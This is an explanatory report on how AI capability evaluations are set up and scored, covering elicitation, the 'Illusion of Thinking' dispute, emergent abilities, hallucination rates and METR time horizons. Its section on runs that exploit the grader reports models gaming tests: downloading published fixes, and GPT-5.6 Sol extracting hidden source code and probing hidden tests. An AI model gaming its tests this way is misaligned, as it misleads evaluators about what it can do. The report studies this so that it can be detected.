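Epoch AI recommends different set-ups for different purposes. To compare models, an evaluator can usually run them all in one standard scaffold. To find out the most that current AI can do, the evaluator needs the leading products and has to work to get the best performance from each model, which evaluators call elicitation. A company choosing a programming assistant should test the product it would buy, at a price it would pay.

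Elicitation matters most when a low score would reassure people. If a model fails to plan a cyberattack in a poor scaffold, an attacker with a better scaffold might still succeed with it. Even the best set-up so far gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may find a better one later.

Tailoring the set-up to each model risks tuning it to the test. METR therefore chooses the scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small set of development tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Its staff also check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated.

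A standard scaffold avoids that risk but can still favour some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes a scaffold based on a formal planning language. GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of four sets of planning puzzles and more than 90% in the fourth when it used the scaffold, but did much worse without it. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% either way. An evaluator would therefore conclude that Gemini was far better at planning if both models were tested without the scaffold, but would find little difference if both had it.

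Developers' own scores usually come from set-ups they have optimised. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that these scores are 2 to 4 points higher than the best results from open scaffolds with the same model. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of one unchanged set-up differed by up to 6 points, so a gap of 2 to 4 points for one model could be luck, but luck wouldn't favour the developers so consistently.

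### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may garble a sentence but still know the grammar. Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asking when a machine's failures reflect a deep difference from people and when they are superficial.

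Test conditions can make a model's score misleadingly low or high. Qwen3.8's low score in OpenCode was probably due partly to cut-off answers rather than worse programming. When models could use the web in early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair in 71% of attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked web access.

To check whether a suspected obstacle or shortcut affects the result, an evaluator can remove it, change nothing else and test again. However, removing an obstacle sometimes means doing part of the task for the model. A calculator removes a distraction from an algebra exam, but in an arithmetic exam it does the work being tested. The evaluator therefore has to decide what the test should measure before deciding which help is fair. Much of a well-known dispute in 2025 was about what a test should measure and which help was fair.

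### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The researchers tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

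The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. The models had to list every move without using tools, and Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked each move.

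On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to about zero. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them a correct method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

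In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the test, partly because it required answers that were too long. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13, so no model could have passed the largest versions. Apple's team later dropped everything above 12 disks. But the collapse came at about eight disks, far below the limit, including by Lawsen's corrected arithmetic. Lawsen also suggested that models were choosing to stop early, and quoted one that said it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. Stopping early can't explain most of the failures, because the models typically made an illegal move long before the end, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks.

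*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks.

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was much more damaging. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet Apple's team had marked models wrong for not solving it. The team removed those cases and pointed out that its models mostly failed from three pairs up, even though the three-pair solution takes only 11 moves. But when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of pairs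 was a poor guide to difficulty. Apple's finding on this puzzle held for the models it had tested, but not for reasoning models in general.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models to write a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. In a small number of trials they nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen took this as evidence that they understood the puzzle. Apple's team replied that such programs were probably in the training data, and that it had banned tools on purpose, as a teacher might make students integrate by hand. The two tests measured different abilities. A model can supply a correct method, as Lawsen's test shows, but can't reliably carry out hundreds of steps by itself, as Apple's shows.

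The second ability might collapse so suddenly because the chance of making at least one error grows with the number of moves. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of moves. That gives 73% for five disks, 8% for eight and about 1 in 30,000 for ten, even though the model is equally reliable on every move. Asking for a few moves at a time doesn't help much, because all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle still have to be right. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found the same collapse on a ten-disk version with scrambled labels, and its results were consistent with an accumulation of small random errors.

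Apple's team had rejected a related explanation because removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words didn't prevent the collapse. Errors could still accumulate, though, because a model's most likely next word can be wrong. But a constant error rate doesn't fully explain why Claude got through about 100 moves with ten disks yet failed before move 50 with twelve. This difference suggests that individual moves also become harder in larger puzzles.

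### Where models stand on such puzzles now

Later models do much better without tools. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave six models nine kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, checkers and River Crossing. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, but average scores dropped sharply at the higher difficulty levels. They interpret an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern-matching rather than real reasoning. Their own formula for compounding errors weakens that interpretation, because it predicts an abrupt drop for any solver that makes occasional slips.

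*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly created planning tasks, while the best specialised planning program solved 234. Gemini did worse when meaningless labels replaced the ordinary names in the problems, but it stayed competitive.

With the right scaffold, a language model can solve long versions of the Tower of Hanoi. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes one such system, which completed the 20-disk version, a task of 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

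The claim that has held up best is that models are unreliable at long, exact computation without tools. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) had models reconstruct a hidden logical formula one term at a time. To find each new term, a model had to work out the combined effect of all the earlier ones. With 15 earlier terms, Sol 5.6 was right 10 times out of 10 and Opus 4.8 six times out of 10. With 127, each was right 3 times out of 100. When they could write and run code, Sol 5.6 was right 50 times out of 50 and Opus 4.8 was right 49 times. Smaller models, at least, needed to run the code. Two that had just solved a step by running a program fell to about chance on the next step when Koplow and colleagues disabled execution, even though the working program was still in their context.

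None of this is evidence of a general barrier to reasoning. Koplow and colleagues themselves cite reports of AI solving open problems, such as OpenAI's September 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes problem, as a sign that reasoning models have some ability to handle problems unlike those in their training data. Tests of what AI can achieve should allow tools, since real users have them. Banning tools makes sense when studying what the model does by itself.

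### Which people, and under what conditions

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus backed the Apple study in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, but admitted that its argument is weakened because many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner calls the habit of judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation". A human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks, guards against this if readers know who the people were and how they worked.

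Evaluators recruit very different people for the human comparison. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tested 12 high-school students, 12 doctoral students and 12 engineers as separate groups, so readers can see which group a model matches. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of experimental results, matched scientists to questions in their own fields, and 74.4% of the scientists had doctorates. METR uses professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience. They start each task with little background specific to it, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and warns that an employee who knows the project would probably be faster.

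"Human level" can mean several things. Imagine a test with 30 questions each on law, medicine and engineering, taken by three specialists, one from each field, who can answer everything in their own field and nothing else. Each scores 33%, but as a team they score 100%. An AI that scores 60% is well above every individual and well below the team.

Counting only the best human attempt also makes the human score harder for an AI to match. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, at least two experts attempted each task, and the "expert" score is the best of their attempts. If two experts each have an independent 50% chance of success, the better attempt succeeds 75% of the time. An AI that succeeds 60% of the time would beat the typical expert but fall short of the "expert" score. Using the best attempt is reasonable for testing whether AI can match the best available people,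 but researchers should then also state how many attempts the AI had.

Time, pay and tools affect people's scores as much as scaffolds and token budgets affect models' scores. *TasteVal* paid its 24 experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before they began, then gave them the same computing power and time limits as the AI. The experts could have an AI model write their code, but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. *SciPredict* had people answer each question twice, the second time with the same background material the models received.

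*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) instead used 420 online workers, paid £15 an hour, who spent about three minutes on each question. They could search the internet and consult AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. This baseline is useful for showing how people with AI help perform on quick tasks, but a model that beat it wouldn't have been tested against unaided people, or against experts with a day to spend.

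Many benchmark papers leave out such details or have no human baseline at all. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks that test AI with images and text. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. Readers of the other 48 can't tell whether people had ten seconds, ten minutes or unlimited time to look at a picture. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks evaluators to state how many people they tested, how they recruited them and how the conditions differed from the AI's. It asks those without a human baseline to explain why and to justify whatever comparison they use instead.

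## Choosing the scoring rule

Two evaluators who score the same outputs by different rules can disagree about whether AI made a sudden breakthrough or which of two models is more trustworthy.

### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

In the early 2020s, language models seemed to gain some abilities suddenly as developers made them larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper listed dozens of examples. On a set of arithmetic problems that included adding three-digit numbers, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost nothing right, but the version with 13 billion parameters did far better. On a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, but Google's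 PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, beat chance. These results suggested that larger models might also gain dangerous abilities without warning.

A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Arithmetic is often scored by exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Errors then compound, as they do over the moves of the Tower of Hanoi. If an answer takes 10 steps and the model gets each one right with independent probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

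| Chance that each step is right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 50% to 80% removes three errors from the average answer but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 80% to 99% removes fewer than two errors and adds 80 points. Someone who plotted only the exact-match scores would see years of low scores followed by a rapid rise, even if per-step accuracy had improved steadily.

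A small test makes the early part of the curve look even flatter. With 100 questions, a model that gets each step right half the time will usually score zero, so it looks no better than a model that can't do any of the steps. The evaluator would need thousands of questions to tell the two apart.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by the number of edits needed to correct each answer, instead of by exact match, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept exact match but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. They also produced "emergent abilities" in image models,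 where they knew of no earlier reports of any, just by choosing a suitable metric.

On multiple-choice questions, a jump can come from a cut-off in the grading. The *p*¹⁰ calculation doesn't explain these cases, because choosing an option is a single step. If a question has two options and the model's probability for the right one rises from 49% to 51%, the model's grade goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for a question like this is the squared difference between that probability and 100%, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps on some BIG-Bench tasks under the multiple-choice grade, and these disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score. Still, the score on a whole test jumps only if the cut-off is crossed on many questions at about the same model size, and the cut-off alone doesn't explain why that would happen.

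### Replies and later evidence

Wei and colleagues had warned in their original paper that exact-match scoring might hide gradual gains. They thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, partly because many of them were on classification tasks, which don't involve long answers.

Wei argued in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what we care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, not a close answer like 37. Scores on some BIG-Bench tasks also jumped under rules that give partial credit. A smooth metric would be most valuable if it could predict the jump, but at the time nobody could work out when scores would rise from the models' loss, even though the loss improved while scores were still flat. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly points out that researchers may find the smooth metric only after they have seen the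 jump on the metric people naturally use.

These replies are persuasive about decisions on whether to use a model. A company that needs correct invoices gains little from a model that gets 90% of steps right, and should care a great deal when the model reaches 99%. But the replies don't show that anything sudden happened inside the model, because the *p*¹⁰ table has a practically important jump in usefulness without any jump in the underlying skill.

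Later experiments suggest that scoring explains many of the jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models saved at different stages of training on two large multiple-choice exams. Whether measured by accuracy, Brier score or the probability of the right answer, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level, then began to improve. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) used many more models than the original studies and found smooth S-shaped curves on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The two findings are compatible, because an S-curve also starts flat and then climbs steeply. If only five models are spread along the curve, the climb can look like a vertical step.

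Luck in training can also produce jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition that differed only in their random starting conditions. Their results fell into two clusters, as if some runs had learned the skill and others hadn't. The clusters remained under a continuous metric, the model's loss on the worst digit of its answer. This metric is closer to exact match than an average would be, but it has no cut-off that could create the gap. If an evaluator has only one model of each size, a jump between two sizes may partly reflect which runs happened to succeed.

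A jump in a score is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model until someone has tried other ways of scoring the same outputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a higher standard, under which the jump should also appear with different prompts and subsets of the tasks, and researchers should look for a mechanism inside the model. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) meets part of this standard by reporting abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. Its models were small, though, and the largest models may not change in the same way.

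All-or-nothing scoring is still common, often for good reasons. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark called GDP.pdf, in which models answer questions about long professional documents. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for 100 documents, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion for that task. In September 2026 the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 33.2%.

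A model that passes 33% of tasks could still be meeting nearly all the criteria. If there is one task per document, each task has about 13 criteria, and a model that met each one independently 92% of the time would pass about a third of the tasks. The share of criteria met would be below 92% if the model tended to miss many criteria in the same task. A manager deciding whether to send the answers to clients unchecked should look at the pass rate. Someone forecasting next year's pass rate needs the share of criteria met, because a rise from 92% to 97% would double the pass rate.

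### What a hallucination rate measures

Exact match gives no credit for either a wrong answer or an honest "I don't know". This makes it a poor rule for a medical or legal assistant, whose users might act on a wrong answer. Several measures are designed to distinguish the two, but one of the most widely quoted is easy to misread.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" takes all the questions that a model did not answer correctly and gives the share on which it answered wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer. It therefore measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Take two invented models, each asked 100 questions:

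| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 30 |
| Wrong | 12 | 21 |
| Declined | 8 | 49 |
| Hallucination rate (wrong ÷ wrong and declined) | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 12% | 21% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 13% | 41% |
| Net score (right minus wrong) | 68 | 9 |

Model B has half the hallucination rate of model A but gives almost twice as many wrong answers. When B answers, it is wrong about two times in five. Its hallucination rate is lower because the rate counts only the questions a model did not answer correctly. B gave wrong answers to 21 of 70 such questions and declined the rest, while A gave wrong answers to 12 of 20.

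The hallucination rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose model B learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, so it now has 50 right, 21 wrong and 29 declined. It gives the same number of wrong answers as before, but its hallucination rate rises from 30% to 42%.

The hallucination rate is still useful because it separates a model's willingness to guess from how much it knows, which the share of wrong answers can't do. It also holds steady when a test loses its easy questions. If the evaluator removes 40 questions that model A got right, A's accuracy falls from 80% to 67% and its net score from 68 to 47, but its hallucination rate stays at 60%. When Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from its test in 2026, most models' net scores fell for this reason. But comparing models by hallucination rate is harder than it looks, because each model's rate is based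 on a different set of questions, the ones that model didn't answer correctly.

Real models in late 2026 showed the same contrast as A and B. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Yet Astra came second in accuracy on the same test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first, with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67, which implies that it got about 12% wrong and had a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, had the next lowest, at 8%, so a low rate doesn't guarantee knowledge.

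Readers who miss the unusual denominator will misread the hallucination rate. Voss (2026) wrote in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", but it gave wrong answers to 4.2% of the questions it didn't get right. Voss also reports that it got at least 45% right, so its wrong answers made up at most 2.3% of the whole test. The same mistake would be much larger for Fable 5.2, whose wrong answers would appear to make up 57% of the test instead of 12%.

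Google's Carbon gives fewer wrong answers than Anthropic's Fable by any of these measures, but it also leaves more questions unanswered, so the choice between them depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A student checking answers against a textbook might prefer Fable, while a pharmacy that couldn't check them might prefer Carbon. The net score assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If Carbon got exactly 45% right, Fable would stay ahead until the harm was about three and a half times the good. If Carbon got more than 45% right, it would overtake Fable at a lower ratio.

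The net score also shows how much models have improved. At the benchmark's launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, which means a net score below zero. A year later, after the firm had removed the easiest questions, the best score was 67.

### Automatic tests and expert review

A computer can usually score the answer to a factual question by looking up the right answer, but it is harder to judge whether software is good. Most coding benchmarks run automatic tests, which take little effort to run and are consistent. But software maintainers also ask whether new code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working.

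In 2025, METR compared automatic tests with human review by having its staff review code that the tests had also scored. METR reports that the model's performance was substantially lower under human review. The comparison covered only 18 tasks and one model, and the reviewers didn't work on the projects concerned.

METR (2026) then ran a larger study with four maintainers of three well-known projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for problems in SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that had passed the automatic tests. The rejected changes were badly written, ignored the project's standards, broke something else, or didn't fix the problem.

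Experts are not a perfect standard either. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI scores by 68%, so a model whose changes maintainers accepted 34% of the time got an adjusted score of 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 35 points below those from the automatic tests before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. The estimate that maintainers would reject about half of the changes already includes the adjustment, so disagreement among reviewers can't explain it.

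The study provides good evidence of a gap between scores from the maintainers and scores from the tests, but little evidence that the gap was growing. The maintainers' scores seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly, but the uncertainty was large. When METR kept only the models that were the best when released, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

A pass-or-fail verdict from an expert can also hide progress. The maintainers accepted a barely larger share of changes from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But many more of the newer model's rejected changes passed the tests and fell short only on code quality, which is usually easier to fix than a repair that doesn't work.

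METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after a reviewer's comments. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the figure of one half can't be assumed to hold for the models of December 2026. Benchmark builders have begun to adopt the stricter standard. FrontierCode 2.0, for instance, has 132 tasks and grades each change on whether a maintainer would merge it.

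Automatic tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. A test might require the exact error message that the original programmer chose. METR found little of this in SWE-bench Verified, whose builders had screened the tests. Maintainers reviewed a few failed AI changes, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected repair for only one problem. OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark, mainly because of contamination (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

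Some work has no automatic test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents METR's latest results, includes tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new tests for AI systems. METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, although models continued to improve quickly on tasks a computer can check.

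The scoring may not explain all of this gap. Designing a useful test is a different task from repairing software and may be harder for AI. Developers also train models heavily on problems with checkable answers, which could make the models better at those problems than at others. The study with the maintainers is better evidence about the effect of scoring, because it applied both rules to the same code.

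### One success, or success every time

An evaluator who runs each task several times has to decide how to combine the results. One option, often written pass@k, is to count a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. Another, pass^k, is to require all *k* attempts to succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the task counts as solved with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ under pass@k and *p*ᵏ under pass^k.

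Here are three invented systems that all succeed on 50% of attempts overall:

| | Any of 3 | All of 3 | Any of 10 | All of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: always solves half the tasks, never solves the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mixed: always solves a third, never solves a third, has an even chance on the rest | 62.5% | 37.5% | 66.6% | 33.4% |
| Erratic: has an even chance on every task | 87.5% | 12.5% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

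With ten attempts, the erratic system scores close to 100% under one rule and close to zero under the other, while the steady system's score stays the same. The mixed system resembles GPT-5 on METR's tasks of about two hours.

The right choice depends on what happens to failed attempts. A mathematician with a proof-checking program can discard nine bad proofs and keep the good one, so any-of-ten is a fair measure of what the model can contribute. It also suits a security agency worried about an attacker who can keep trying until something works. An airline whose chatbot quotes refund rules to thousands of customers needs the right answer every time, so it should use all-of-*k*.

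Any-of-*k* can be misleading if the user cannot recognise the good attempt. The evaluator uses the answer key to find the success, but a user without the key sees only a set of conflicting answers. Random guessing can also score well, since ten guesses at a four-option multiple-choice question will include the right answer 94% of the time. Evaluators who report any-of-*k* should therefore say how someone would find the successful attempt in practice, and how much work it would take to check the others.

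### Runs that exploit the grader

Sometimes a model gets a passing score without doing the task, for instance by finding the expected answer in a hidden file. Suppose that in 100 runs a model solves the task 60 times, fails 20 times and cheats 20 times. The score is 60% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 80% if cheating counts as success, and 75% (60 out of 80) if the evaluator drops the runs with cheating.

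Counting runs in which a model cheated as failures assumes that it would have failed them all without cheating, which may underestimate a model that could have solved some of those tasks. Counting them as successes gives credit for a skill the test wasn't meant to measure. Dropping them assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

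The choice of scoring rule made a large difference when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to work out what the hidden tests checked.

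| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

The estimates differ so much partly because the test had very few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so how a few runs on those five are scored can change the estimate a lot. When METR dropped the cheating runs, it had no results for several of the most informative tasks.

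METR didn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, based on Sol's other benchmark scores and the general trend. That is reasonable, but the conclusion came mostly from evidence outside the test.

Evaluators who have time can do better by closing the loophole and running the task again, as Liu and Han did when they blocked web access. Clearer instructions may also help, since METR notes that the wording of a task and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. But rerunning tasks only addresses cheating that someone noticed. METR searches its logs with AI models and keywords, then has several people check the suspicious runs, and any exploit this process misses still counts as a success.

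How often a model cheats is worth reporting separately, whichever scoring rule the evaluator chooses. Two models could both score 60% on 100 tasks, one with 40 honest failures and the other with 20 honest failures and 20 attempts to fool the grader. A company about to let one of them work unsupervised would want to know which one had tried to cheat.

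## Setting thresholds

Once an evaluator has scores, someone has to decide what score is high enough. METR's time horizon shows the effect of that decision clearly, because anyone can change the required success rate without changing the tasks, runs or scoring. Depending on the rate required, GPT-5's results in August 2025 could support a claim that it handled half-minute, two-hour or twelve-hour tasks.

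### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They first timed skilled professionals on 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, picking out a particular type of file from four file names, took three seconds. Converting data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies took eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If one person took an hour and another took four, the geometric mean is two hours (an ordinary average would be two and a half). For 21 tasks METR had no human times and relied on researchers' estimates.

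Each AI then attempted each task about eight times, and METR recorded every attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks with graded scores, METR set a pass mark based on human performance. For the eight-hour machine-learning tasks, the pass mark was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. If METR had averaged the graded scores instead of using pass marks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would have been nearly two hours, roughly double the published figure. Kwa and colleagues think that would overstate its ability, because an average score of 50% is easier to reach than matching a person half the time.

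The next step is to fit a curve that relates success to task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

where *t* is the length of the task in minutes and *p* is the AI's chance of success. The fraction p/(1−p) gives the odds, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. The logarithm on the left is the natural logarithm, and the one on the right goes up by one whenever the task length doubles. The number α reflects how capable the AI is overall, and β reflects how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. A computer finds the α and β that best fit the passes and fails, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

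Finally, the evaluator picks a success rate and reads off the matching task length, measured in human working time. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours, and METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### GPT-5 at seven thresholds

In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 137 minutes for a 50% success rate and 25 minutes for 80%. METR (2026) has since enlarged the test to 228 tasks, which raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, and newer models have much longer horizons. But the two original figures are enough to reconstruct the curve relating success rate to task length.

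At 50%, the odds of success are 1 to 1, which has a logarithm of zero. At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, which has a logarithm of 1.386. Going from 137 minutes to 25 takes 2.45 halvings, so β is 1.386 divided by 2.45, or about 0.56. Halving the length of a task therefore multiplied GPT-5's odds of success by about 1.76. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, which has a logarithm of 4.595. Dividing that by β gives 8.1 halvings, which reduces 137 minutes to about half a minute.

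| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 29 seconds | Extrapolated |
| 95% | 4 minutes | Extrapolated |
| 90% | 9 minutes | Extrapolated |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| 20% | 12.5 hours | Extrapolated |
| 10% | 34 hours | Extrapolated |

The threshold can also change which model is ahead. A LessWrong forum thread by tdko lists horizons at the 50% threshold of 110 minutes for Grok 4 and 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3. At the 80% threshold, o3 and Claude 4 Opus held the record before GPT-5, at 20 minutes, so Grok 4 must have been behind them. But small gaps between models could easily be noise, since the 95% confidence intervals for GPT-5 ran from 1 to 4.5 hours at the 50% threshold and from 8 to 65 minutes at the 80% threshold.

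The choice of threshold matters less for measuring how fast AI is improving. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%, but that both had grown at about the same rate.

### Why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon

The half-minute estimate of GPT-5's 99% horizon is very sensitive to the 80% horizon. If we keep the 50% horizon fixed and move the 80% horizon across its confidence interval, the 99% horizon goes from under a second to nearly 12 minutes.

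The time horizon at a given success rate also depends on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler curve, in which an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. With a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, that curve gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, well inside METR's interval. Its 99% horizon is two minutes, four times as long as the one from the other curve.

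METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results at one end affect the estimate at the other. To show this, METR (2026) changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Removing the failures on these short tasks made the curve steeper. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones.

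METR gives several reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time reliably. A few broken tasks could also distort the result. METR (2026) estimates that the test would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. The current test has 228 tasks in total, ranging from one second to 30 hours.

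Measuring a 99% horizon would take hundreds of tasks. A system that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row, so a perfect score on 300 tasks only just supports the claim that a system fails less than 1% of the time. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If mistakes in the instructions or scoring made 2% of them impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

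METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since those at 50% and 80% do. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured the trend at higher rates.

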